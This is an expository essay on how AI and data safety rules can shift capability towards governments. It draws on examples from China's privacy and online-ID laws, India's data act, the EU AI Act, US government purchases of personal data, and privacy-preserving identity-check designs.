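# How safety regulation of AI can concentrate capability in the state

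## What it means for a safety rule to concentrate capability in the state

Safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, executive orders and technical standards that governments use to try to keep AI systems from harming people. Some rules require developers to test their products, report accidents, or keep dangerous models away from the public. Others give an official body new work, such as inspecting models or tracking who owns powerful computer chips. Both kinds can shift power between a government and everyone else, sometimes intentionally but often as a side effect. The same issue arose earlier with privacy law, identity systems, nuclear energy and cryptography. It is now disputed in the United States, where the federal government introduced controls on advanced AI models in 2026.

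Whether a shift of power towards the state is bad depends partly on the alternative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two ways AI could concentrate power. In the first, companies with the most data build better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. In the second, states use AI for surveillance and automated administration. Individuals lose control in both cases, so a rule that weakens one kind of concentration can still leave people worse off if it strengthens the other.

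### Capability and the state's share of it

Capability means the practical ability to do something at scale, using data, infrastructure, computing power, models or skilled people. It differs from legal authority. A statute may allow a tax office to audit every household even though the office has only enough staff to audit one in a hundred. A police force with a searchable archive of faces can identify people in a crowd whether or not any law permits it.

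State concentration is a rise in the government's share of capability, either because the government gains capability or because private actors lose it. Suppose a government holds 20 units of some capability and private actors hold 80, so the government's share is a fifth. A rule that gives the government another 20 units raises its share to a third (40 out of 120). A rule that halves private holdings also raises it to a third (20 out of 60), even though the government can do no more than before. If the government and private actors both double their holdings, to 40 and 160, the government gains a great deal of absolute power, but this is not state concentration because its share is still a fifth. Nobody can really count capability in units, and estimates of share are safest when they cover one capability at a time, such as identifying faces or training large models.

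Talcott Parsons drew this distinction in sociology in 1960, when he separated the power of A over B from the power of A and B together, as the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* explains. If the amount of power is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss, but two sides that cooperate can both become more powerful. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) formally models a similar idea. The elites who run a state and the citizens outside it each invest in their own capacity and then contest for control. The state becomes despotic if the elites start far ahead and stays weak if society does. When the two start roughly level, each has a reason to keep investing, and the state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one, whose rulers have no rival to keep up with. This is a theory illustrated with historical cases (Prussia, Montenegro, Switzerland),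 so it does not prove much about any given law, but it suggests that the same push towards a stronger state can bring a weak state into balance with society or make a balanced one despotic.

The state's absolute power matters as well as its share of capability, because absolute power is what an individual faces. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state, from infrastructural power, the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but little means of reaching a subject who was out of sight. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot kill or expropriate their opponents, but the state taxes income at source and can enforce its will almost anywhere within a day.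 Capability as defined above is close to infrastructural power, except that companies can hold it too. Mann treated the two kinds of power as separate in principle but linked in practice. As infrastructural power grows, so does the volume of binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely, even where dominant groups can still resist. A rule may therefore leave the balance between a government and the largest firms unchanged and still greatly increase the state's power over a person with no lawyers.

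Much of that reach comes from information. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word legibility for the degree to which a central office can see and record what goes on in a society. He argued that premodern states knew little about their subjects' wealth, land, whereabouts or even identity. Officials gradually imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers, each of which reduced a varied local practice to a standard form that a clerk could read. He compared the result to a modern beehive, whose removable frames let the keeper inspect the colony and take honey without destroying it. Scott regarded these simplifications as ordinary tools of government, as useful for poor relief and public health as for rounding up an unwanted minority. In his account, the great disasters of social planning also required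 an overconfident faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to impose it, and a civil society too weak to resist. He denied that this was a case against the state itself, and he thought large-scale capitalism simplified the world just as aggressively.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use such thresholds as a stand-in for a model's capabilities and risks. It also suggests that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, which would let them withhold compute as well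 as measure it. Licensing goes further by forbidding an activity unless an authority has approved it beforehand. In the scheme that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes, a developer would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before regulators let it market a model.

### Four questions for judging a rule

Four questions bring out most of what matters about a rule's effect on power:

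1. Does it limit private actors?
2. Does it exempt the state?
3. Does it give the state data, infrastructure or access that it lacked?
4. Can a court, a legislature or the public check how the state uses these?

The effect of a limit depends on its exemptions. A ban that binds both companies and public agencies may leave their relative capabilities unchanged. A state exemption, which frees government bodies from a rule that binds private actors, increases the state's share of capability even though no official receives anything new. There can be decent reasons for an exemption, such as a criminal investigation, but the state's share still grows.

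New data, infrastructure or access increases the state's power in absolute terms. A later government can undo some of these gains more easily than others. A legislature can withdraw access to a company's system, but the state will still have any data it has copied, and it will find another use for a data center.

The question about outside checks is mainly about function creep, the later use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, adds that the change is hard to notice while it is happening, because what look like small extensions together alter what the system is for. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has published the stronger view that algorithmic systems normally operate this way and that such repurposing should surprise nobody. The usual legal defence is purpose limitation, a rule that data or access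 given for one purpose may not be used for another.

Bad answers to the first three questions do not by themselves show that a rule is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, about AI and power in general, that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration needs to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The question about outside checks therefore matters a great deal. It is also the hardest to answer from the text of a law, since a court may have the power to review an agency and never hear a case.

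### An invented example

Suppose a city wants to stop shops from selling alcohol to minors. Under one version of the rule, the clerk reads the date of birth on the customer's card and nobody writes anything down. Under the other, the clerk scans the card and a terminal queries a municipal database, which returns a yes or a no and logs the customer, the shop and the time. To protect privacy, the city orders shops to delete their own copies of these records within a day.

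| Question | Card check | Municipal database |
|---|---|---|
| Does it limit private actors? | Yes: no sale without a check | Yes: no sale without a check, and shops must delete their records |
| Does it exempt the state? | No: the bar in the city theatre must check too | Yes: the duty to delete does not bind the city |
| Does the state get something it lacked? | No | Yes: a log of who bought alcohol, where and when |
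| Can outsiders check its use? | There is almost nothing to check | Not as drafted: any city department may search the log |

With 400 shops each making 200 checks a day, the log grows by 80,000 entries a day, or about 29 million a year. Detectives soon ask who bought a bottle near the scene of a burglary. The health department asks for a list of daily buyers so it can offer them treatment. Both requests have some merit, but the council didn't vote for age checks for either purpose.

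The database catches forged cards that a clerk would miss. The city could keep that advantage and eliminate most of the log by having the system return only a yes or no and store nothing. So using a central database matters less than retaining the data that passes through it. Limiting what the records can be used for would also help, but it is less secure because a later council can amend the ordinance and search existing records.

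### What would have happened anyway

The example is easy to judge because the city starts with no existing capability, whereas real governments usually have some. If the police were already buying card-payment records from a data broker, the purchase log adds little to what they can find out. But if the council had rejected a purchase log two years earlier and accepted it only as child protection, the city has the log because of the safety rule. Judging a rule's effect therefore means comparing what the state can do with the rule to what it could do without it, and we can observe only one of these.

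Comparing a state's capability before and after a safety rule is a poor test of whether the rule concentrated it. Mann found that infrastructural power grew over the long term in both pre-industrial and industrial societies, so a stronger state will have followed almost any rule of the past two centuries, whatever the rule did. Emergencies also shift power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, expect crises to restore the state's dominance in physical force, while control of information drifts towards whoever holds the most data. In AI, national security is a rival explanation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US government may seek greater control over AI development as it grasps the military stakes, and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A government with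 that ambition might acquire the same models and chips without a safety law. Better evidence comes from what officials asked for before the safety argument appeared, and from similar places that never adopted the rule.

A safety reason may be sincere, a pretext, or, probably often, both. The planners in Scott's history believed in their schemes, which also suited their interests as officials. The four questions can be answered without settling the motive, because a log holds the same entries whatever the reason for building it. Motive matters more for predicting what officials will do next. A rough test of motive is to offer officials a version of the rule that protects people equally well but gives the state less. An official who cares only about under-age drinking should be content with a database that stores nothing. Refusal is some evidence of another aim, though cost or technical problems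 can also explain it.

### Firms can gain at the same time

Critics often complain that safety rules entrench large companies, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals cannot. This differs from state concentration because it moves power from small private actors to big ones and need not give the government anything. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it happens because regulators depend on firms for expertise that comes mixed with self-interest, and because the largest firms have the lobbyists, engineers and lawyers to shape a rule's wording and then litigate over its meaning.

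Both effects can follow from one rule. If each terminal in the invented city costs $3,000, the supermarket chain pays and some corner shops stop selling alcohol, while the city still gets its log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that central control over access to AI chips invites both capture by established AI firms and abuse by authoritarian governments. The two effects can also reinforce each other. Grey and Segerie cite research which found that facial recognition companies receiving government surveillance contracts increased their total software production by 48.6%. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in a Cato Unbound essay (2010), described an ancient parallel in Flavius Apion, a landlord under the emperor Justinian. Apion's hired soldiers beat his tenants, out of the emperor's effective reach, and Apion also headed the emperor's bureaucracy.

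### A regulator needs capability too

Much current writing on AI governance starts from the premise that a regulator without technical capability cannot regulate. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that governing requires both ability, meaning the practical power to understand, inspect and enforce, and legitimacy, the basis on which a public can hold that power to account. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". A regulator without ability can order a company to be transparent but cannot tell whether it has complied. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states that cannot track existing and new AI hardware may lose the option of restraining AI development altogether, even if they later want to.

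On this view, a rule that gives the state something it lacked may be doing exactly what it should. The objection is a good one, and it rules out treating every gain in state capability as a cost. It leaves open how much capability a given task requires. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, offer a modest answer. They want governments to build their own teams and tools for measuring AI systems, and they point to a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Without such work, they predict, companies will fund measurement schemes that suit their own commercial interests. (Clark's affiliation on the paper is the AI company Anthropic.)

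Whittlestone and Clark say one benefit is that governments could reuse the measuring infrastructure for different purposes. Reuse makes sense for a public agency on a budget, but it also makes function creep possible. Their proposal keeps that danger small by limiting officials to examining what any customer can buy, with no privileged access to a company's internal property. An agency that tests facial recognition products under this limit gains little beyond knowledge of how they fail. The limit is harder to keep when the regulator wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into computers. The regulator then needs the model before any customer has it, and a successful test leaves the agency with a working method of attack.

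## Privacy and AI laws that bind companies more tightly than governments

Privacy laws work mostly by making personal data harder to hold. A company needs a legal ground for collecting the data, must tell people what it is for, must delete it once it has served its purpose, and risks a fine if it doesn't comply. A state exemption can excuse public bodies from all of these rules or just one. Even an exemption only from the duty to inform people can shield an agency, because someone who never learns that it keeps a file on them can't challenge the file in court. As companies shrink their databases and agencies keep theirs, the state holds a growing share of personal data.

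A law that reduces the data companies hold also reduces the supply to government, because many agencies demand or buy data from companies. Exempting government from the law therefore most benefits a state that collects its own data, as China's does. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) quotes Premier Li Keqiang as saying in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the data in China. It is unclear how that share could be measured. The paper's narrower claim, that companies have no close substitute for video from police street cameras, is easier to accept.

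### China's Personal Information Protection Law

China's first general privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect in November 2021. It also covers the government, so a commentary in the American magazine Reason overstated the case when it described the statute as a law for private companies that leaves the government's own data harvesting alone. Article 33, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), applies the law to state organs, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* (2021) takes to include courts, legislatures and agencies at every level. Article 34 forbids a state organ to go beyond its legal powers or to handle more data than its duties require. Article 26 allows cameras in public places only for public security and bars other uses of the images without consent.

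The state gets its latitude duty by duty:

| | Company | State organ |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed, unless another listed ground applies, such as performing a contract | Not needed where a statutory duty requires the data |
| Notice to the person | Needed, unless another law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary | Same exceptions, plus any case where notice would impede the organ's duties |
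| Right to see one's own data | Yes, unless the secrecy exception applies | Lapses whenever the organ may withhold notice |
| Sanction for a grave breach | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and possible closure | An order to correct the breach, and discipline for the officials responsible |

Together, these exceptions mean that a police bureau that thinks notice would hamper its work needs neither to get consent from the person it is watching nor to notify them, and that person cannot demand a copy of the file. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) cites the legal scholar Jamie Horsley's view that the notice exception would almost certainly cover national security and law enforcement. Article 34 still sets a limit, but it does so by reference to "laws or administrative regulations", and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the administrative regulations. The executive can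 therefore loosen the limits on its own powers.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers all kinds of data. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. Those bodies must follow an approval procedure, but the law does not require a judge to be involved. The law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's permission.

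### The Cyberspace Administration and Didi

Enforcement falls mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which Jia, citing Horsley, describes as essentially a party institution. It drafts the detailed rules, coordinates the other ministries and vets large transfers of data abroad. The privacy law also requires it to support public online identity services. To enforce the law's protections for personal data, officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records and inspect its equipment. They may confiscate the equipment if they find evidence of illegal data handling and the head of their own department approves in writing.

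The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review of Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, in July 2021, after Didi had reportedly ignored official warnings to delay its listing on an American stock exchange. A year later the regulator fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the company's fine at more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% ceiling.

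The official explanation, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), lists 16 violations over seven years and 64.709 billion pieces of illegally handled information. Didi had collected 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data and almost 12 million screenshots from their photo albums, and it stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. But about 86% of the total consists of inferences that Didi drew, without clearly telling passengers, about where they meant to travel, which city they lived in and when they were away. The law excuses a state organ from giving such notice when it would impede the organ's duties. The regulator also alleged that Didi had data practices that seriously affected national security, but refused to publish those findings.

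The announcement did not transfer Didi's data to the government. The case is good evidence that China limits the data private companies hold, and that a regulator can force a giant company to comply. It is much weaker evidence that the state acquired anything beyond whatever material investigators collected as proof.

### Ant Group's credit data

Regulators did press for a transfer in the case of Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of Alibaba. Ant scored borrowers using records from its Alipay app and passed most of the lending risk to others. According to its 2020 share prospectus, partner banks and investors funded about 98% of the credit it arranged. Regulators halted the share sale in November 2020. In April 2021 the central bank told Ant to break its "monopoly" on information and to move its credit scoring into a licensed company. That September Ant's consumer-credit service,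 Huabei, said it would report borrowers' records to the central bank's credit database. Reuters reported the same month that Ant and a state-owned investment group from Zhejiang province would each take 35% of the new scoring company, and that the remaining owners would include other state-backed firms.

Some of this had a sound prudential basis, since banks that carry the losses ought to know how much a borrower already owes, and public credit registers are common in democracies. But a credit register needs loan balances and repayment records, and a scoring company with state shareholders could draw on much more of Alipay's customer data. Jia recounts an earlier privacy dispute, in January 2018, when the Cyberspace Administration rebuked Ant for automatically enrolling users in its private social credit scheme. The regulator then ordered Ant to change its system, whereas the 2021 remedy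 moved data and ownership towards public bodies.

In October 2023, China unveiled a separate agency, the National Data Administration, to develop and regulate data infrastructure and resources. Its job is to put data to use in the economy, and the Data Security Law had already provided for markets to trade it. A privacy regulator that restricts data collection and an agency that promotes data circulation can coexist fairly easily, as long as the state decides what circulates.

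### Why such a state protects privacy at all

Jia argues that public anger is the main cause of China's privacy laws. Outsiders usually cite the leadership's interest in building trust in online commerce, influencing international rules, and protecting national security, which Jia accepts as partial causes. Chinese life moved online very fast, a black market in personal data flourished, and scandals followed. The leadership responded by presenting itself as citizens' protector against criminals, greedy companies and careless local officials. In Jia's account, this wins the leadership credit and softens criticism of its own surveillance, so privacy law helps maintain the surveillance state.

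His best evidence is a case that the other three explanations fit badly. Gansu and Inner Mongolia had let traffic police search drivers' phones after an accident to see whether they had been in use. In 2019 a legislative office in Beijing found that these rules violated citizens' constitutional right to "freedom and privacy of correspondence", and the regions repealed them. Roadside phone searches have almost nothing to do with digital trade or foreign spies, but motorists hated them. The rise in enforcement also fits his explanation. State media reported that public prosecutors brought 147 public-interest filings over personal information in 2019 and 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022.

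The traffic case shows that Chinese privacy law can take a power away from the police, but such cases are unusual. More often, authorities use the law to discipline officials for exposing data. In one typical case, a county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi posted the identity numbers, addresses and bank accounts of more than a thousand farmers online, and took them down after prosecutors intervened. Privacy claims that conflict with central policy tend to lose. A court in Shandong refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's data because pandemic rules required the pharmacy to keep it. Jia searched the national database of judgments in August 2023 for cases mentioning the new law and found 165 entries, of which 83 were criminal, 50 civil and just one administrative, the type of case in which citizens challenge officials. Jia warns that the sample is unrepresentative, and Chinese courts do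 not publish everything, but one administrative case in 165 is still very few for a law that nominally binds every ministry.

It is harder to tell whether legitimation is the main motive. State media and model court cases exist to flatter the state, so they would show a caring leadership whatever its motives were. Jia sensibly argues that the authorities had other motives in the Didi case and overstated the privacy concern, but that the violations were large and the concern was at least partly real.

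### What government data does for facial recognition companies

Two economic studies trace how data and software pass between the Chinese state and the companies that work for it. Beraja and colleagues asked whether a company that gains access to police data also becomes better at making commercial products. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. The economists called a police contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median when the agency awarded it, and data-scarce otherwise. They then compared firms before and after their first police contract, using this model:

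y_it = Σ_T β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ_T β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of commercial software products that firm i has released by half-year t. T_it is the time before or after the firm's first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich. The term α_t absorbs whatever affects all firms in a period, γ_i absorbs whatever is permanently different about one firm, and ε_it is the error. The coefficients β2_T trace how output changes around any police contract. The coefficients β1_T, the main estimates in the study, measure the extra output that comes with a data-rich one. Since every firm in the comparison won a police contract, general advantages such as money or prestige should largely cancel out.

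Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had shown no difference in trend before the contract, and the result held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai or controlled for the contract's value and the wealth of the area. One weakness is that the neural network that sorted products into commercial and governmental had a median accuracy of 72%, but the estimates stayed about the same under stricter thresholds for calling a product commercial.

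*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines AI's role in political control. The study used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the economists used weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest in places where police had already accumulated more AI. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies had no such effect. Police forces that bought more of it also hired fewer officers afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, an example of capability growing without headcount.

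The 48.6% rise in software output that Grey and Segerie cite also comes from this paper, which measured it two years after a firm's first police contract in a place with recent unrest. The paper found no measurable harm to firms without contracts. The state and its suppliers therefore both gained, which fits Parsons's idea of power held by A and B together. The economists caution that AI is not the main source of China's stability, and that repression is not the main basis of its AI industry.

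Neither study shows what effect privacy law had. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before the Personal Information Protection Law came into force in 2021, and the economists did not compare places with stricter and looser privacy rules. Their theoretical model treats government and private data as substitutes. On that assumption, a law that made private data scarcer would make police data more valuable to a company, and a police contract more attractive. An exemption could plausibly tie companies closer to the state in this way, but the idea remains untested.

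### India's exemption by notification

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains a blunter exemption than China's. Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the entire Act, on grounds that include national security, friendly relations with foreign states and public order. The exemption also covers any personal data a named body passes to the central government. Under section 17(4), state bodies that remain covered need not erase personal data when it has served its purpose or when the person asks. A Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints, can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees on companies.

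The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months before most duties take effect. Under the rules, agencies that process data to hand out benefits or licences must collect only what is necessary, keep it secure and keep it no longer than required. But companies must retain personal data and processing logs for at least a year. The government can also demand information from any company on security grounds and forbid the company to reveal the request. A shopping site could therefore have to keep a customer's data after the customer asks for it to be deleted, partly for the state's benefit.

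On paper, India's Act protects people less against the state than China's law does, since the Chinese law has no clause for exempting a whole agency. In practice, India's courts make a large difference. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, so an agency exempt from the Act must still show that its intrusions have a basis in law and are proportionate. Citizens can bring that challenge before judges who are independent of the government. It is doubtful how well this works for secret surveillance, because people rarely know that they have a case.

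### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, whoever uses it, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. It exists partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which limited what the drafters could regulate. It still leaves a gap in the law, because governments have some freedom to decide what counts as national security, and a spy agency and a police force can use the same face-matching software.

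Police use is a different matter. The Act prohibits police from identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric data in real time, and then allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

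A member state must first pass a law permitting such use. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. The conditions for searching recorded footage for a suspect are looser.

These clauses have applied since February 2025, except for the conditions on recorded footage, which are part of the Act's later rules on high-risk systems. The clauses restrict the state as well as favouring it. The ban on real-time identification binds police but not shops or stadiums, which answer to the EU's general data protection law instead. Some prohibitions bind everyone, including the one on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The state's main advantage is secrecy. Police and migration authorities register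 their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, and the Act requires no registration for national security systems.

### The United States and the data market

Strict rules for companies and loose ones for government are only one route to concentrating capability in the state, and the United States should be fairly safe from that route. It has no general federal privacy law for companies. The closest thing to a general statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, binds federal agencies, though with wide exemptions for law enforcement and intelligence. Congress has regulated particular kinds of private-sector data, such as medical and credit records, and many states have passed broader laws of their own.

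The result is a large commercial market in personal data, and the government is one of the customers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data anyone can buy, as the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021.

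In January 2022, a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence reported on intelligence agencies' purchases of personal data, and the Director's office released a declassified version in June 2023. The panel found that the data on sale covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as material that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. It said that a government could never have forced billions of people to carry a tracking device, but that smartphones had achieved the same result without force. The agencies did not fully know what they were buying, and the panel's first recommendation was to catalogue it. The panel considered the data valuable for intelligence work and did not propose giving it up.

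Change since then has been modest. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. In May 2024 the Director issued a framework that requires extra approvals and record-keeping for sensitive purchases. It does not require a warrant, and a later director can rewrite it. A year later The Intercept reported that the intelligence agencies were planning a shared portal for buying such data. Congress also passed a law in 2024 that forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but does not restrict sales to American agencies.

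In *Privacy in Authoritarian Times*, a TeachPrivacy summary of his 2026 article, the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls privacy a fundamental safeguard against authoritarian overreach at a time of relentless data collection. The American experience supports him where the state buys data from companies, because a rule that stops companies from collecting the data limits both. A federal law that stopped phone apps from collecting location histories they don't need would reduce what the FBI can buy, even if the law exempted the FBI by name. Such a law would limit the police far less in a Chinese city, where they own the cameras.

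## Identity and age checks that run through the state

If people have to prove who they are through a server the government runs, it can collect records of their lives without buying them or exempting itself from privacy law. Laws against online fraud and laws that keep children off pornography sites and social media lead to many such checks. How much the state learns depends mainly on how each check works.

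### Who can see a check

An identity check involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier, and usually runs like this:

1. The issuer, such as a passport office, confirms a fact about a person and gives them a credential, which may be a plastic card or a digitally signed file.
2. The holder keeps the credential in a pocket or on a phone.
3. The verifier, such as a shop or a website, asks for proof.
4. The holder presents the credential.
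5. The verifier makes sure that it is genuine.

The way a credential is checked largely determines who gets a record of its use. The issuer learns nothing when a shop assistant looks at the hologram on a card, or when a website checks a digital signature with the issuer's public key, which the site can download once and use for every visitor. But in many systems the issuer's own server has to confirm each credential, so the issuer can see who is proving their identity, to whom and when. The issuer may discard this information, but if it keeps it, someone who logs in to a clinic, a trade union and a dating site in one evening leaves three entries in the log. Those entries reveal a good deal about the person, even though none contains a message or a diagnosis.

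Central verification has the advantage of catching a cancelled credential at once and letting the issuer compare a face or fingerprint with one on file. In an offline system, the issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials that every verifier downloads in full, though the list will always be slightly out of date.

An offline check may still tell the website too much, since a signed copy of a passport contains a name and an address as well as an age. Selective disclosure lets the holder reveal one fact and hide the rest. For each fact a_i, such as "over 18", the issuer picks a random number r_i and computes

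h_i = H(r_i, a_i)

where H is a hash function, a calculation that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The issuer signs the list of all the h_i. The holder then shows the website the signed list, together with a_i and r_i for the one fact it needs. The website repeats the calculation and confirms that the result is on the list.

A credential's signature looks the same each time it is used, so it works as a serial number. Two websites can use it to match their visitors, and a website that sends it to the issuer can learn the visitor's name. Giving each holder a batch of single-use credentials prevents websites from matching visitors, but an issuer that keeps copies of the credentials can still identify the visitors.

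A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove that they are an adult, the holder's phone shows that it knows a signature σ and a date of birth b such that

Verify(pk, σ, b) = 1 and b ≤ today − 18 years

where pk is the issuer's public key. Neither σ nor b leaves the phone, and each proof contains fresh randomness, so the issuer and the website cannot identify the holder from the proof even if they pool their records. The technique has limits. It is no use where the law requires the person's name, and the website may still see an internet address. An adult could also lend an untraceable proof of age to a child, which is why designers usually tie the credential to one phone.

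Some governments already run checks without keeping a log of them. New Zealand's NZ Verify app reads digital credentials, and the Public Service Commission's *Privacy statement for NZ Verify* says the app does not collect or keep the personal information in them. Germany's AusweisApp, which reads the chip in a national identity card, lists a user's past checks only if the user has turned on that history.

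### China's national online identity service

Chinese cities began requiring online services to collect users' real names in 2009, and national law has required it since 2017, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025). Companies therefore accumulated huge stores of identity numbers. The government's remedy is to check identities itself, which it began piloting in June 2023, according to China Daily. Six government bodies, led by the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry), issued the governing rules, *Measures for the National Online Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025.

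To enrol, a user downloads the state's app and holds an identity card against the phone, which reads the card's chip. The user then scans their face, confirms a phone number registered in their own name and sets an eight-character password, according to a Chinese university's guide to applying for the credential. The user receives a "network number" and a "network certificate" that carries it. The number has ten letters and digits and contains no personal details, but it stays the same for life, according to the Tsinghua University professor Zheng Fang, quoted in Huanqiu's *What is national online identity authentication?*. To link a university account, a user scans a code on the website, then blinks, turns their head and opens their mouth for the camera, according to Tsinghua University's guide to real-name authentication.

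The website normally receives only a result, confirmed or not. If the law requires the website to keep identity details, the state service supplies the minimum with the user's consent, and the service may also flag that a user is a minor or elderly. A website that has accepted the state's confirmation may not also demand the user's name or identity number, unless another law requires it or the user agrees.

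It is less clear what the state keeps. Its service has to hold enough to connect a network number to a person, and Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 describe a store of identity numbers, photographs and other details. The Measures limit collection to what authentication needs and forbid other uses without consent, but "laws and administrative regulations" can override this limit on use, as they can in China's privacy law. The Measures also let the service withhold notice from users where the law requires secrecy. They set no retention period, and they neither require nor forbid a log of which websites a person has used. The police ministry can build such a log because the answers come from the state's platform.

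The ministry argued in its explanation of the 2024 draft that the service would protect privacy by greatly reducing the identity data that platforms collect beyond their needs in the name of real-name rules. In the Yangcheng Evening News's *What are the network number and network certificate?* (2026), Zheng gave the example of a shopping site, which may not record the customer's identity if it uses the service. This is a serious argument, because Didi had kept its drivers' identity numbers in plain text, and data can't be stolen from a company that never held it.

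Critics object to where the data goes and to what the state could do with a single credential. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 warn that officials could revoke one certificate and shut a person out of every participating platform at once, whereas someone banned from Weibo today can still post elsewhere. The Berkeley researcher Xiao Qiang, quoted in *China's New Internet Law Raises Privacy Fears for 1 Billion Users* (2025), called the system "an infrastructure of digital totalitarianism". Weibo also censored the debate, suspending the account of a Tsinghua law professor who had compared the scheme to the health codes that controlled people's movements during the pandemic. Her comparison has some force, because in June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red to keep them from protesting over frozen savings. The city later punished five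 officials for it.

The law firm Bird & Bird took a milder view, according to Biometric Update's *China's online ID plans could inspire authoritarian regimes, say human rights groups*. It said that because the scheme is voluntary, its purpose does not seem to be greater oversight of the internet. The Measures require government departments to keep other ways of proving identity, and platforms must give equal service to people who use those alternatives. As long as that holds, losing a certificate is only an inconvenience. Liu (2025) notes in *China tightens internet controls with new centralised form of virtual ID* that compulsory checks had already made anonymity nearly impossible. The police could usually identify a user by asking the platform. The service could let them identify users faster and see across platforms, without having to ask a company.

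By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled in the service, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau (2026) reported on the first anniversary of the rules. That is less than 4% of China's 1.1 billion internet users. More than 530 apps and websites accept the credential, including WeChat, Taobao and the six largest state banks. The service had carried out 280 million checks by July. The total had reached 170 million by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's summary of the official data protection report (2026), so the service averaged roughly 560,000 checks a day in the first half of 2026. The bureau also counts 25 laws, regulations and policy documents that mention the service, some of which tell organisations to prefer it. In November 2026 the Chongqing police extended it to 38 of their online services, including replacement identity cards and certificates of no criminal record, according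 to Wang's (2026) article for China National Radio's website.

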